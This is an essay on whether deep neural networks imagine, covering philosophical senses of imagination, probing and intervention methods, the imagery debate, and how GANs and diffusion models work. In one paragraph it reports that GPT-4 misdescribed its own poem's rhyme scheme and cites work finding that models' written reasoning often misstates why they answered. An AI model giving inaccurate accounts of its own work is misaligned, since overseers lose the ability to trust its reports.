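# Do deep neural networks imagine? Looking for mental imagery and non-committal attitudes in network processing

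## What does it mean to imagine, and how can one look for it inside a network?

Imagination is the capacity to represent things without taking them to be so. A person can imagine a road she did not take, a wedding a year away, or how a room looks from the other side of the table, without believing, wishing for or expecting any of it. Philosophers study imagination for its role in pretence, fiction, planning and understanding other minds. In recent years, some have asked whether deep neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image generators, can imagine too. These systems produce stories and pictures that would count as works of imagination if a person had made them.

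Discussions of whether networks imagine often run three questions together. The first is whether the output is imaginative, for example whether a poem is novel or surprising. The second is whether the states inside the network that led to the poem have the format and function that imagining has in people. The third is whether the network is conscious. Answering one does not settle the others, at least without further argument. A person can vividly picture a burning building and produce nothing, and a poem can surprise its readers however it was made. We can hope to answer only the second question by examining a network's processing.

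### Two senses of the word

Philosophers have not settled on a single definition of "imagine." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, last revised January 2026) reports that Kendall Walton, who wrote perhaps the most influential modern book on the subject, described a range of typical cases, asked what they have in common, and admitted that he could not say. Philosophers have had more success distinguishing the word's senses.

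Suppose a traveller at airport security is waiting for her backpack to come out of the scanner. She may picture the bag lying on an officer's table. This is imagistic imagining, which consists in having mental imagery, a perception-like representation that the matching sensory input did not cause. No light from a bag on a table is reaching her eyes. She may also entertain the thought that the officers have pulled her bag aside, though she has no reason to think so and does not wish it. This is attitudinal imagining, which means taking a proposition (something that can be true or false) as supposed, pretended or fictional, without committing oneself to its truth. The backpack example comes from Kind and Langkau's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on imagination and creativity. They call attitudinal imagining "propositional imagining" and point out that it can also involve a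 picture.

Imagistic and attitudinal imagining often occur together, but the first can occur without the second. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads a news alert that King's College is on fire. She believes the report and pictures the flames as she reads. She is imagining the fire in the imagistic sense, since she has imagery of it, but not in the attitudinal sense, because she takes it to be true.

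The distinction is Neil Van Leeuwen's. His *Imagination and Action* treats the attitude a person takes and the representation she takes it towards as two independent dimensions of a mental state. Imagery belongs to the representation, so it can occur in both belief and make-believe. When a man crossing his bedroom in the dark visualizes an armchair and steers around it, the image is part of his belief about where the chair stands. If he pets an imaginary cat, an image guides his hand in much the same way, but it is part of a pretence. The image alone doesn't show which of the two he is doing. An image can even leave open what a person is imagining, since the same picture would serve for Elvis Presley and for a convincing impersonator.

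Whether the attitude can occur without any imagery is more controversial. Kind thinks imagining always involves imagery, but Van Leeuwen reports that many scholars disagree. He also distinguishes the imagining that underlies pretend play and fiction from supposition, which people use more in inference and argument, though he leaves a rigorous account of the distinction for another occasion. Attitudinal imagining in the broad sense covers both.

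Van Leeuwen's third sense, constructive imagining, is the process of building a representation over time, such as when a detective pieces together how a murder happened and ends up believing the result. Kind and Langkau wonder whether this is a separate kind of imagining or only something people do with the other two.

Because the two senses of imagining are independent, neural networks need a separate test for each. An image generator might have something like imagery without taking an attitude to any proposition, while a language model writing a short story might treat its sentences as fiction without any imagery.

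### Langland-Hassan's proposal

In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Peter Langland-Hassan proposes starting from a definition of imagination and then examining a deep neural network's processing to try to discern whether it satisfies that definition. For the imagistic sense, this means asking whether the system uses mental imagery in generating its products. For the attitudinal sense, it means asking whether the processing realizes representations with propositional content, and whether the system treats that content in the relevant non-committal way.

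The conclusions we can draw from inspecting a network depend on how strong the definition of imagining is. Langland-Hassan's example grants only that imagery is necessary for imagistic imagining. In that case, finding no imagery shows that the network doesn't imagine imagistically, but finding imagery doesn't show that it does. If imagistic imagining simply consists in having imagery, finding imagery is enough. Disputes about human imagination, over the format of imagery and what makes an attitude non-committal, also carry over to networks.

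Langland-Hassan did not carry out the inspection, and he says he cannot hope to settle the matter in one chapter. Part of the trouble is a disagreement that goes back to the 1980s. Some theorists hold that the processing in a neural network can implement sentence-like or picture-like representations at some higher level of description. Others hold that such networks simply have no representations of either type. On that view a search for a proposition inside a network would find nothing to which an attitude, committal or not, could attach. (He also offers a route from creativity to imagination that does not require opening the network up.)

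He was writing in late 2023, though the volume, *The Oxford handbook of philosophy of imagination and creativity*, edited by Kind and Langkau, came out on 27 March 2026, according to the University of Geneva's record. His examples, GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney, are now several generations old. The question is less dated, partly because researchers now have more ways to examine what goes on inside a network.

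A model's description of how it produced something is also output, and it needs to be checked against the actual process. Kind has suggested that we know other people have used their imagination in large part because we can talk to them about how they worked. Langland-Hassan tried this with GPT-4, asking it to write a poem and then to give its reasons for writing it as it did. GPT-4 replied, among other things, that it had chosen an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymes AABB. This is one exchange with an old model, and people also misdescribe how they work. However, Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites work by Turpin and colleagues suggesting that the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer often gives a false account of why it answered as it did.

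### Layers, weights and activations

A deep neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and does simple arithmetic on them in a series of layers, sometimes hundreds. Each layer contains many units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to units in the next layer.

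A deep neural network gets its weights through training. Langland-Hassan gives the example of a network that detects goats. Its weights start at random values. Training consists of showing the network images, comparing its answers with the right ones, and adjusting the weights slightly after each round to reduce the error. After thousands or millions of rounds, the network can respond correctly to pictures of goats that were not in its training set. No one has given it a rule for recognizing goats. Whatever rule it follows is spread across its weights, perhaps in a form that no natural language could easily express. One could in principle read an older kind of AI program, made of explicit if-then instructions, to find out what it did, but a trained network has no such instructions to read.

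Weights stay fixed once training is over, while activations change with every input. Chalmers connects this to the philosophical distinction between standing and active mental states. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. In a network, the counterpart of this standing belief would be in the weights, and the counterpart of a judgment someone is making right now would be in the activations. In the cases above, imagining starts and stops, so if a network imagines, the episode should show up in the activations, and the ability to produce it would be in the weights.

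The activations of one layer at one moment form a list of numbers, h. If the layer had two units, h would be a point on a plane. Real layers have thousands, so h is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The same geometry applies there, and most methods for reading a network use it.

### Four kinds of generative network

A generative network learns to produce new items that resemble its training data. One kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN), consists of two networks with separate weights. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The detector receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images, and classifies each as real or fake. Training adjusts the generator when the detector correctly identifies a fake, and adjusts the detector when it mistakes a fake for a real photograph. The generator's random numbers specify a point in its latent space,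 the space of compressed internal codes from which a generative network produces its outputs. Neighbouring points usually produce similar images.

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to images and train the network to estimate that noise, so that subtracting the estimate approximately restores the original. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often a few dozen times, while a numerical encoding of the user's text prompt guides each step. Many of these models work in a latent space, and a separate decoder then converts the result into pixels. A researcher can stop the process at any step and examine the partly formed image or the activations that produced it.

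A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of activations for each token, and every layer adds its results to these lists. A layer first applies an operation called attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens in proportions that the network computes afresh for each text, and then does a further computation on each list separately. Researchers call these running lists the residual stream, and this is where they most often look for representations. After the last layer, the network uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

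A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. In a common design, the encoder turns patches of an image into lists of activations, a small connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes the image and the user's question together. A photograph of a cat and the word "cat" can therefore pass through the same layers, so researchers can compare how one network processes an object shown in an image with how it processes one that is only mentioned in the prompt.

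### Reading activations and changing them

Say that a researcher wants to know whether some layer of a language model registers that a passage is about fire. She collects passages, some about fire and some about other things, feeds each one to the model, and records h every time. Then she trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. The usual choice is a linear probe:

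p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of the probe's weights, one for each activation in h. The term w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that the passage is about fire. Training the probe adjusts only w and b, leaving the language model unchanged.

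A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which the presence of a concept varies. One can estimate the direction for fire with little compute by averaging h over the passages about fire and subtracting the average of h over the other passages.

An invented example with two activations shows how these fit together. Two passages about fire give h = (3, 5) and h = (5, 5), with an average of (4, 5). Two passages about something else give (0, 1) and (2, 1), with an average of (1, 1). The concept direction is the difference between the averages, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The probe here uses w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3.9, chosen so that p = 0.5 midway between the two averages, though training on real data would find its own values. For the passage at (5, 5), w·h is 3 + 4 = 7, and 7 − 3.9 = 3.1, so p is about 0.96. For the passage at (0,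 1), the sum is −3.1 and p is about 0.04.

So far the researcher has only read the activations. In a causal intervention, she changes them during processing to see what the network then does. She might *add* the concept direction. Adding (3, 4) to (0, 1) gives (3, 5), the position of one of the fire passages, and raises p from 0.04 to 0.87. She might *remove* the concept by subtracting the part of h that lies along the direction. For (5, 5), that part is 7 times (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a p of about 0.02. Or she might *swap* activations, running the model on one passage with activations saved from another.

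Chalmers reviews well-known examples of the second, bolder half of this work. In Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers identified a direction in the residual stream that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They found it with a sparse auto-encoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, rather than by subtracting averages. When they amplified activity along this direction, the model's answers became obsessively focused on the bridge. Meng and colleagues used swapping on the model GPT-J, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer gave that answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. A certain middle layer made the most difference, apart from the last layer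 before the output, where an effect would be expected.

### Why a decodable property may go unused

A successful probe shows that a property is *decodable*, meaning that the activations contain information about it that a simple formula can extract. It does not show that the network itself extracts that information. To see the difference, suppose that the next layer of the network in the invented example contains one of two units. Unit A computes h₂, the second activation. Unit B computes 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂.

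| Passage | h | Probe p | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About fire | (3, 5) | 0.87 | 5 | −0.6 |
| About fire | (5, 5) | 0.96 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Not about fire | (0, 1) | 0.04 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Not about fire | (2, 1) | 0.13 | 1 | 1.0 |

The probe classifies all four passages correctly whether the rest of the network receives only unit A's output or only unit B's, so a researcher could not tell from its accuracy alone which of these networks she had. Unit A's output differs between the fire passages and the others. Unit B's output is −0.6 and 1.0 for the fire passages, and the same two values for the others. Adding the concept direction to (0, 1) would move the probe from 0.04 to 0.87 but leave unit B at −0.6, so if the rest of the network receives only unit B's output, the network's behaviour would not change.

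The activations in a language model carry a great deal of information about the words that produced them. A passage about fire is likely to contain "smoke" or "flames", so a probe can succeed by detecting this vocabulary. It can also succeed by using information that an early layer computed but that nothing later in the network depends on.

This is why Chalmers puts more weight on probes combined with an intervention. His best example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello. They used probes to decode the state of the board from the network's activations, including whether a black tile lay on the square e4. Decoding alone might show only a correlation. When researchers altered the activations to correspond to a white tile on e4, the network made moves more appropriate to a white tile there, so its choice of moves evidently depended on the activations that the probe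 had read.

The difference between what can be decoded from a network and what the network uses also parallels a distinction in philosophical accounts of what makes an inner state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers describes two broad families of answer, one based on information, or how the state correlates with the conditions in the world that cause it, and the other based on use, or the state's role in what the system does next. Theories that combine the two are increasingly common. A probe provides evidence about information, but evidence about use requires an intervention.

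Interventions have weaknesses too. Removing the concept in the example left h at (0.8, −0.6), some way from any point that an actual passage produced, and a network in such an unusual state may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to fire. A successful intervention can also change less than it seems to. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it generated advice telling a tourist to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", so the edit changed something narrower than a person's belief about where the tower stands.

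Imagination is also hard to probe for because researchers lack labels for it. To train a probe, they have to know whether the property is present in each example. In Othello, they can see this from the board. Chalmers observes that the method suits belief-like states, but that it is not obvious how to extend it to goals and other attitudes without independent information about them. Researchers don't have a record of when a network was imagining. They can label passages as fiction or news, and a probe may well learn to separate the two perfectly. But those labels describe the passages, not how the network processes them. A network could register from a text's opening words or style that it is a story, and still process every sentence as it would in a news report.

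## What would count as mental imagery in a network?

Mental imagery should be easier to look for than a pretending attitude, because a researcher who asks a network to imagine a triangle knows to check for a triangle. But she first has to decide what would count as a mental image of one, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about that.

On the oldest definition, mental imagery is a kind of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* reports that early experimental psychologists such as Francis Galton and Wilhelm Wundt used the term for an episode that feels rather like perceiving, and some philosophers still include consciousness in the definition. If they are right, nobody can find imagery in a network without first settling whether the network is conscious. Psychologists and neuroscientists now mostly define imagery in other ways, partly because people's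 reports of their experience differ so much. Some say they experience nothing when they try to visualize an apple. The newer disputes are about the format of an image and its cause, and we can turn both into tests for a network.

### Rotating blocks and scanning an island

A picture and a sentence can both represent a red apple on a green table, but many parts of the picture represent parts of the scene, while hardly any parts of the sentence do. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images represent in roughly the way pictures do. Much of the early evidence came from timing people on imagery tasks.

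Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed an unfamiliar object, an arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same object twice, usually at different angles. The other half showed an object and its mirror image, which no rotation could make match. Using mirror images kept participants from answering by spotting a feature that only one of the objects had. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as fast as they could without making mistakes.

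When the objects were the same, response times rose linearly with the angle between them, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds at 180°, depending on the person. The average rate was roughly 60° per second. Participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other. They took no longer when the object was turned in depth than when it was turned in the plane of the page, even though turning it in depth changes the drawing's whole outline and turning it in the plane only tilts the drawing. So if people were rotating anything, it was more like a model of a solid object than a flat picture.

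According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, Just and Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of the task and proposed another explanation, that larger angles took more glances back and forth between the drawings. But when Cooper and Shepard showed people a single tilted letter, with no second drawing to glance at, response times still rose with the tilt, though less neatly. People blind from birth show the effect too, presumably by rotating imagery of touch or movement, so imagery in a network need not be visual.

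Kosslyn's own experiments were about distance. In the best known, reported in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball, 1978), eleven students memorized a map of an invented island with a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, sand and grass. They drew the locations from memory until every point was within 0.64 cm of its true position. With the map gone, they pictured it, focused on one object and heard the name of another. If the second object was on the map, they imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. The seven locations make 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Response time rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.97.

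Kosslyn and colleagues also tested whether people were working through a remembered list, in which distant objects have more entries between them. They used rows of letters, varying distance and the number of letters in between separately, and found that distance affected response times even when there were no letters in between. They then repeated the island experiment with a group who only had to say, as quickly as possible, whether the second object was on the map. For this group the correlation fell to 0.09. They concluded that distance affects response times only when people scan an image. They call images "quasi-pictorial" because an image is not an object and has no literal length, but they claim that images represent distance in the same way as the states that underlie seeing.

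### Pylyshyn's reply

Zenon Pylyshyn had argued against the picture view since the 1970s, but his *Mental imagery* (2002) notes that it was still nearly universal in research on imagery, even though many had come to question it for vision. The alternative is that images are more like descriptions, though a description in this sense doesn't have to be a sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* counts anything non-pictorial as a description, including a string of binary code or a formula such as RIGHT-OF(hut, tree).

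Pylyshyn argued in 1981 that a description could produce Kosslyn's response times because people draw on tacit knowledge. They know that a flying speck takes longer to cross an island than to reach the nearest tree, so when asked to imagine the flight, they reproduce what they know would happen, including how long it would take, perhaps without noticing. As evidence, he noted that changing the instructions or the form of the task changes the results for both scanning and rotation, in ways that depend on what participants believe and want. If the times came from a fixed property of the medium, as the time to draw a line across a screen might, beliefs should not affect them.

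The 0.09 correlation counts against the idea that people must step through a chain of stored entries whenever they look something up. But Pylyshyn could easily accept it, since nobody had asked that group to imagine a flight, so it doesn't settle which of the two views is right. His account looks less natural for Shepard and Metzler's experiment, where nobody told the participants to use imagery. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge is at best a partial explanation of the findings, and that it isn't clear what theory Pylyshyn was proposing instead of theirs.

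The experience of a mental picture also doesn't reveal whether the underlying representation is a picture or a description, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it could rest on either. Similarly, a crude image of a rabbit on the surface of a box could come from a slide projector inside or from a computer running on binary code, and someone looking at the surface could not tell which. Daniel Dennett argued for descriptions on the grounds that most people who visualize a tiger can't say how many stripes it has. A description can leave the number out, while a picture seems bound to show some number. Jerry Fodor answered that a blurry picture might not show a definite number.

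Brain imaging has since provided better evidence for the picture view. The early visual cortex is laid out much like the retina, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring parts of the visual field. When someone visualizes a triangle, a roughly triangular pattern of activity appears there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a clear case of pictorial format, at least on some definitions. Beliefs about how long things take can't easily explain such a pattern, but the pattern doesn't show whether later stages of processing rely on its shape. Several researchers, including some of the original participants, have declared the debate dead. A 2003 study found that researchers with vivid imagery tended to favour pictures, while those with fainter imagery tended to favour descriptions.

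If imagery has to be pictorial, a network without picture-like representations has no imagery. If Pylyshyn was right, human imagery may not be pictorial either, and, as Langland-Hassan points out, the lack of pictures in a generative network then does not rule out imagery. On a view like Pylyshyn's, imagery presumably differs from other thought in its subject matter, which is how things look. A network could meet that condition by representing shapes, colours and arrangements in any code and using those representations to work out, say, whether a pine tree is a darker green than a frozen pea. This condition is weak, and it may not distinguish having an image of a pine tree from knowing a fact about pine trees.

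### Why a grid of pixels is not enough

The pictorial view is more definite. It requires separate parts of an activation pattern to stand for separate parts of a scene, and parts that are close together in the scene to have counterparts that are close together in the pattern. To test for this, a researcher could give a network scenes that differ only in the top-left corner and record which activations change. She could also alter one patch of activations and see whether only the matching region of the output changes.

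Response times are not much use here. A standard network that answers "same" or "different" in a single pass does the same amount of arithmetic for blocks 20° apart as for blocks 160° apart. A language model that reasons in writing might write more for larger angles, but its training text probably includes descriptions of these experiments, so Pylyshyn's objection applies quite literally. A researcher can instead look at the activations directly. If the network solves the task by rotation, she might find activations that match the object turned by 40° partway through processing a pair that differs by 80°.

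The format condition is too weak on its own, because ordinary digital images meet it. In a phone's photograph of a suitcase, each pixel stands for a small region of the scene, and neighbouring pixels stand for neighbouring regions. The same is true of the grid of numbers that any image-recognition network receives as input, and of the picture that an image generator produces. If the format were sufficient, a phone would have mental imagery whenever it stored a photograph.

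It is also not obvious what makes the grid pictorial. *Exorcizing the Ghost of Mental Imagery* argues that, considered just as information, arrays like this are another form of symbolic code. A small example shows why someone might think so. Suppose a strip of three pixels has brightness (9, 0, 2), and a unit multiplies them by the weights (1, 2, 3) and adds the results, which gives 9 + 0 + 6 = 15. If the last pixel moves to the front, giving (2, 9, 0), and the weights are rearranged in the same way, giving (3, 1, 2), the total is still 6 + 9 + 0 = 15. The same holds for any number of pixels, so a layer in which every unit receives every pixel can compute the same thing from a scrambled photograph as from an intact one, as long as its weights are rearranged to match.

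In a convolutional layer, common in image networks, the layout of the pixels does, by contrast, affect what the layer can detect. Each unit receives only a small block of neighbouring pixels, and the same weights apply to every block, so the layer can no longer pick out edges if the pixels are scrambled. Ned Block made the related point, in defence of pictures in the brain, that what kind of representation something is depends largely on the system in which it functions.

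This also bears on a dilemma that Pylyshyn posed for his opponents. As *Functional versus real space* (2003) describes it, they can say that images are "really spatial" or "only functional", and he found neither option convincing. A network's activations are numbers in computer memory, and their physical positions on the chip are usually irrelevant, so they can be laid out like a picture only in the functional sense. The example suggests that activations should count as laid out in this sense if later operations treat some of them as neighbours and others as far apart, and would go wrong if the layout changed.

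Definitions of pictorial format can also give different answers for the same activations. Suppose a network stores the position of the hut on Kosslyn's island as two numbers, its distance east and its distance north. Christopher Peacocke's criterion for pictorial format requires magnitudes to represent magnitudes, and the two numbers arguably meet it, since a larger number stands for a greater distance. But neither number stands for a part of the island, so they fail a definition that requires parts of the representation to stand for parts of what it represents. A researcher who reports picture-like activations should say which definition they meet.

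Even the stricter version of the format condition is too easy to meet. A convolutional network processing a photograph has a pictorial representation and relies on its layout, but this is closer to seeing than to imagining.

### Where the processing comes from

Bence Nanay's definition, which Langland-Hassan quotes, treats mental imagery as perceptual processing that matching sensory input did not trigger. The working definition given at the start has the same exclusion but requires only something perception-like. Nanay's definition requires no particular format and no consciousness. If a woman's eyes are closed and her visual cortex represents a triangle, she has visual imagery by this definition, even if she experiences nothing.

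Only stimulation of the matching kind has to be missing. Hearing a friend's voice with your eyes closed may bring his face to mind, but the input is auditory and reaches the visual system only through other processing. If a blank sheet of paper covers the middle of what you are looking at, your visual system may fill in what is behind it from the surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both as imagery. A network would do the equivalent by producing visual activations from a text prompt or a sound recording, or by filling in a missing patch of an image.

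For a network, the definition gives two conditions. The first is that no matching input is driving the activations. This condition needs care with vision-language models, because a photograph shown early in a conversation usually stays available to the model's attention mechanism while it processes later questions. Answering a question about that photograph is therefore more like still looking at it than remembering it.

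The second condition is that the processing is perceptual, meaning the kind the network uses when it does have matching input. Langland-Hassan suggests that generative networks may qualify because they reuse what they learned in perceptual tasks, but this would need to be checked for particular systems. In people, there are several kinds of evidence that imagery and perception share processing. Borst and Kosslyn (2008), in *Visual mental imagery and visual perception*, found that the time people took to scan a pattern of dots rose with distance at comparable rates whether they were looking at the pattern or picturing one they had just seen. Bisiach and Luzzatti studied patients who ignored objects in one half of their visual field after brain damage, and found that they neglected the same half of what they imagined.

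A researcher could give a network a version of the second test by finding the activations it relies on for the left half of photographs, disabling them, and then asking for a scene in words. If only the left half of the imagined scene got worse, that would be good evidence of shared processing. It would be much better evidence than the word "cat" and a photograph of a cat activating the same concept direction, which might indicate only that the topic is cats. The overlap needs to be in the detail that seeing supplies, such as the cat's shape, its colour and where it is sitting.

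Even if a network used the same processing for imagery and perception, that would not show that its images were pictures. Pylyshyn took the same view of the human evidence, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point, since if perception itself uses descriptions, imagery could share everything with it and still not be pictorial. So a network could meet Nanay's criterion of shared processing without meeting Kosslyn's criterion of pictorial format, while a phone meets only Kosslyn's.

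Nanay's definition is also very inclusive. When someone sees a cat behind a picket fence, the visual system represents the parts of the cat that the planks hide, early in processing and with no matching contour on the retina. If that is imagery, then almost all seeing involves imagery, and an image-recognition network that represents the hidden half of a cat has it too. Some philosophers resist this, for example by proposing that people see the visible parts and merely form beliefs about the rest, though this does not easily explain why the hidden contours show up in the visual cortex so quickly. Imagery in this sense also need not be imagining. A tune stuck in someone's head is auditory imagery, but the person may be trying to get rid of it. Whether a network can produce an image on request is therefore a separate question.

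### What later stages do with it

Dennett described a fool who puts a television camera on his car and connects it to a small screen under the bonnet, so that the engine can see where it is going. Nothing in the car uses the image. Dennett meant this as an objection to pictures in the head, which would seem to need an inner eye to look at them. Block and Kosslyn replied that an ordinary mechanism can take the place of the inner eye. The example also suggests that an image counts as mental imagery only if later stages use it the way they use a percept, which neither its format nor its origin guarantees.

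A researcher could test for this by having a network imagine Kosslyn's island from a written description, then altering the activations that represent the well so that it lies further north. The network might then give different answers about what is near the well and which way to walk from the hut. If those changes match the ones that follow when it is shown an altered map, the network is using the image as it would use a percept. If its answers stay the same, the image may be a by-product. The table applies the three conditions to invented cases.

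| Case | Parts stand for parts | Perceptual processing without matching input | Used as a percept is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph stored on a phone | Yes | No | No |
| A design program drawing an unbuilt house | Yes | No, since nothing in it is perceptual | No |
| A recognition network filling in a half-hidden cat | Perhaps, in its early layers | Yes, on Nanay's definition | Yes, if it helps to identify the cat |
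| A network in which the word "cat" revives cat-photo activations that nothing later depends on | Perhaps | Yes | No |

None of these is a convincing case of imagining. The recognition network comes closest, but it may only be completing something present in its input. The case for imagery would be strong if a network met the second and third conditions for an object entirely absent from its input. If it also met the first, neither side of the old debate would have much reason to object.

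### The suitcase and the hidden cat

Even if a network has an image, it can be unclear what the network is imagining. Someone can use the same visual image to imagine a suitcase standing alone in her living room and to imagine one with a cat completely hidden behind it. The idea that one image can serve different imaginings is called the Multiple Use Thesis, a name the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Paul Noordhof. An image generator asked for each of these scenes could correctly return identical pictures, and nobody could tell from a picture which request it answered.

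Shepard and Metzler's participants seemed to rotate solid objects, not flat drawings. A network that similarly represented a room in three dimensions might avoid the suitcase problem, because its representation could include a cat behind the suitcase. It still would not distinguish Elvis Presley from his impersonator, the earlier case, if the two have the same shape from every angle.

For this reason many philosophers think that imagistic imagining combines an image with a sentence-like supposition or label that helps fix what the image represents. Nick Wiltsher rejects this hybrid view, and Dominic Gregory argues that some imaginings consist of imagery alone. If the hybrid view is right, finding imagery in a network would show at most that the network pictures a scene that looks a certain way. One would also have to find the supposition or label to show that it imagines a suitcase with a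 cat behind it.

The user's prompt is an obvious candidate for the label, since it mentions the cat, but it comes from outside the network. The network would have to encode the prompt and keep that encoding connected to the image, and the encoding would have to amount to more than the separate concepts of a cat and a suitcase. The usual view of human imagination is that the imaginer's intention determines what she pictures, so she is picturing Elvis because she meant to picture him. It is unclear whether a network has such intentions. Daniel Munro and Margot Strohminger argue that in some cases the causal history of the image determines what it depicts, whatever the person intended. On their view, a face that a network learned from photographs of Elvis might depict Elvis even without a label.

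## Do image generators have mental images?

When an image generator is asked for a burning building, the picture it produces doesn't show whether it had a mental image of one. A painter could paint the same picture from imagination or by copying a photograph. Any mental image would have to be among the activations that lead to the picture, and how these arise depends on the kind of generator.

### One pass through an adversarial network

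The generator in a generative adversarial network makes a picture in a single pass. Its layers typically turn random input numbers into a coarse grid of activations, then into finer and finer grids, the last of which is the picture.

The generator is trained using the detector's output. Suppose the detector gives a generated goat a probability of 0.1 of being a real photograph. The generator's score is commonly the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, and from that how a small change to each of the generator's weights would affect it. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score. If the detector later gives one of the generator's goats a probability of 0.3, the score has fallen to about 1.2.

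The generator itself never receives a photograph. It is like a forger who has never seen a real banknote and knows only which changes to his own notes would make the inspector less suspicious.

### Buckner's answer to Fodor

David Hume thought that all our ideas come from experience and that the imagination rearranges them. Jerry Fodor listed four things that rational thought requires and that he believed a theory like Hume's could not explain: producing examples of an abstract category to reason with, fusing simple ideas into new ones such as a unicorn, making decisions in new situations by simulating experience, and distinguishing causal from semantic relations between thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn called it cheating for Hume to assign all four to the imagination without saying how it worked.

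The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, argues that generative networks can supply the missing mechanism. To recognise a goat, an image-recognition network gradually discards details such as pose, size and colour until what remains indicates a goat. A generator works in reverse, starting from an abstract code and adding a plausible pose, size and colour. So it can produce an example of a category, and it learns to do this from data, without built-in knowledge of goats.

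The other operations are moves in latent space. Suppose a latent space has only two dimensions, and the codes for birds with folded wings average (1, 1) while those for birds with spread wings average (1, 3). The difference, (0, 2), is a direction for spread wings. If the code for a horse is (4, 1), adding this direction gives (4, 3), which the generator might turn into a winged horse. Another direction might correspond to rotation, so that moving along it shows the horse from successive angles, including angles missing from the training images.

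Buckner's examples are now dated. He pointed to a website that shows a new photorealistic face of a non-existent person at every visit, and he had a GAN render Hume's "winged horses, fiery dragons, and monstrous giants", with dreamlike results. The first version of OpenAI's DALL-E could draw a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog. Current generators, most of which are diffusion models or close relatives rather than GANs, make such composites routinely. Arranging objects is harder for them. According to *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026), generators have improved quickly at giving a single object the right attributes but more slowly at placing several objects as the prompt specifies.

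Arithmetic in latent space always produces a code, but the generator may be unable to turn that code into the intended image. Hedayati, Beaty and Wyble (2021), in *Seeking the Building Blocks of Visual Imagery and Creativity*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in red and 5 to 9 in green. One part of the network compressed each image into a code for shape and a code for colour, and a decoder rebuilt the image from both. They also trained the network to produce the codes from labels, so that it could draw a red 2 without being shown one. It never drew a green 2 in 150 attempts, although it had learned to put green everywhere a green 2 would need it. Adding pictures of clothing in both colours to the training set did not help. Large generators evidently do better, but Hedayati and colleagues point out that the training sets of such generators are too big for anyone to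 be sure which combinations are new.

Buckner's argument seems to me strongest as a reply to Fodor. It shows that a network without innate ideas can perform some of the functions that Hume assigned to the imagination. It is weaker as evidence of mental imagery, which Buckner does not claim to have shown. The researcher, not the network, finds the rotation direction and decides how far to move along it. In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, the participants did the rotation themselves and used the result to judge whether two objects matched.

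### One step of a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns by restoring damaged pictures. In the common version that works in a latent space, an encoder compresses a training image into a code z₀. Engineers mix this code with random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

Here α_t and σ_t set the proportions of image and noise at noise level t. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and an encoding c of the image's caption, and returns an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(z_t, t, c). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

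‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

which is the squared difference between the actual noise and the estimate. The estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean code:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − σ_t ε_θ(z_t, t, c)) / α_t

A single number from the code illustrates one training step. Suppose its clean value is 2, the noise is −0.5, α is 0.6 and σ is 0.8. The network receives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.8. If it estimates the noise as −0.35, the squared error is 0.0225, and the estimate of the clean value is (0.8 + 0.28) / 0.6 = 1.8.

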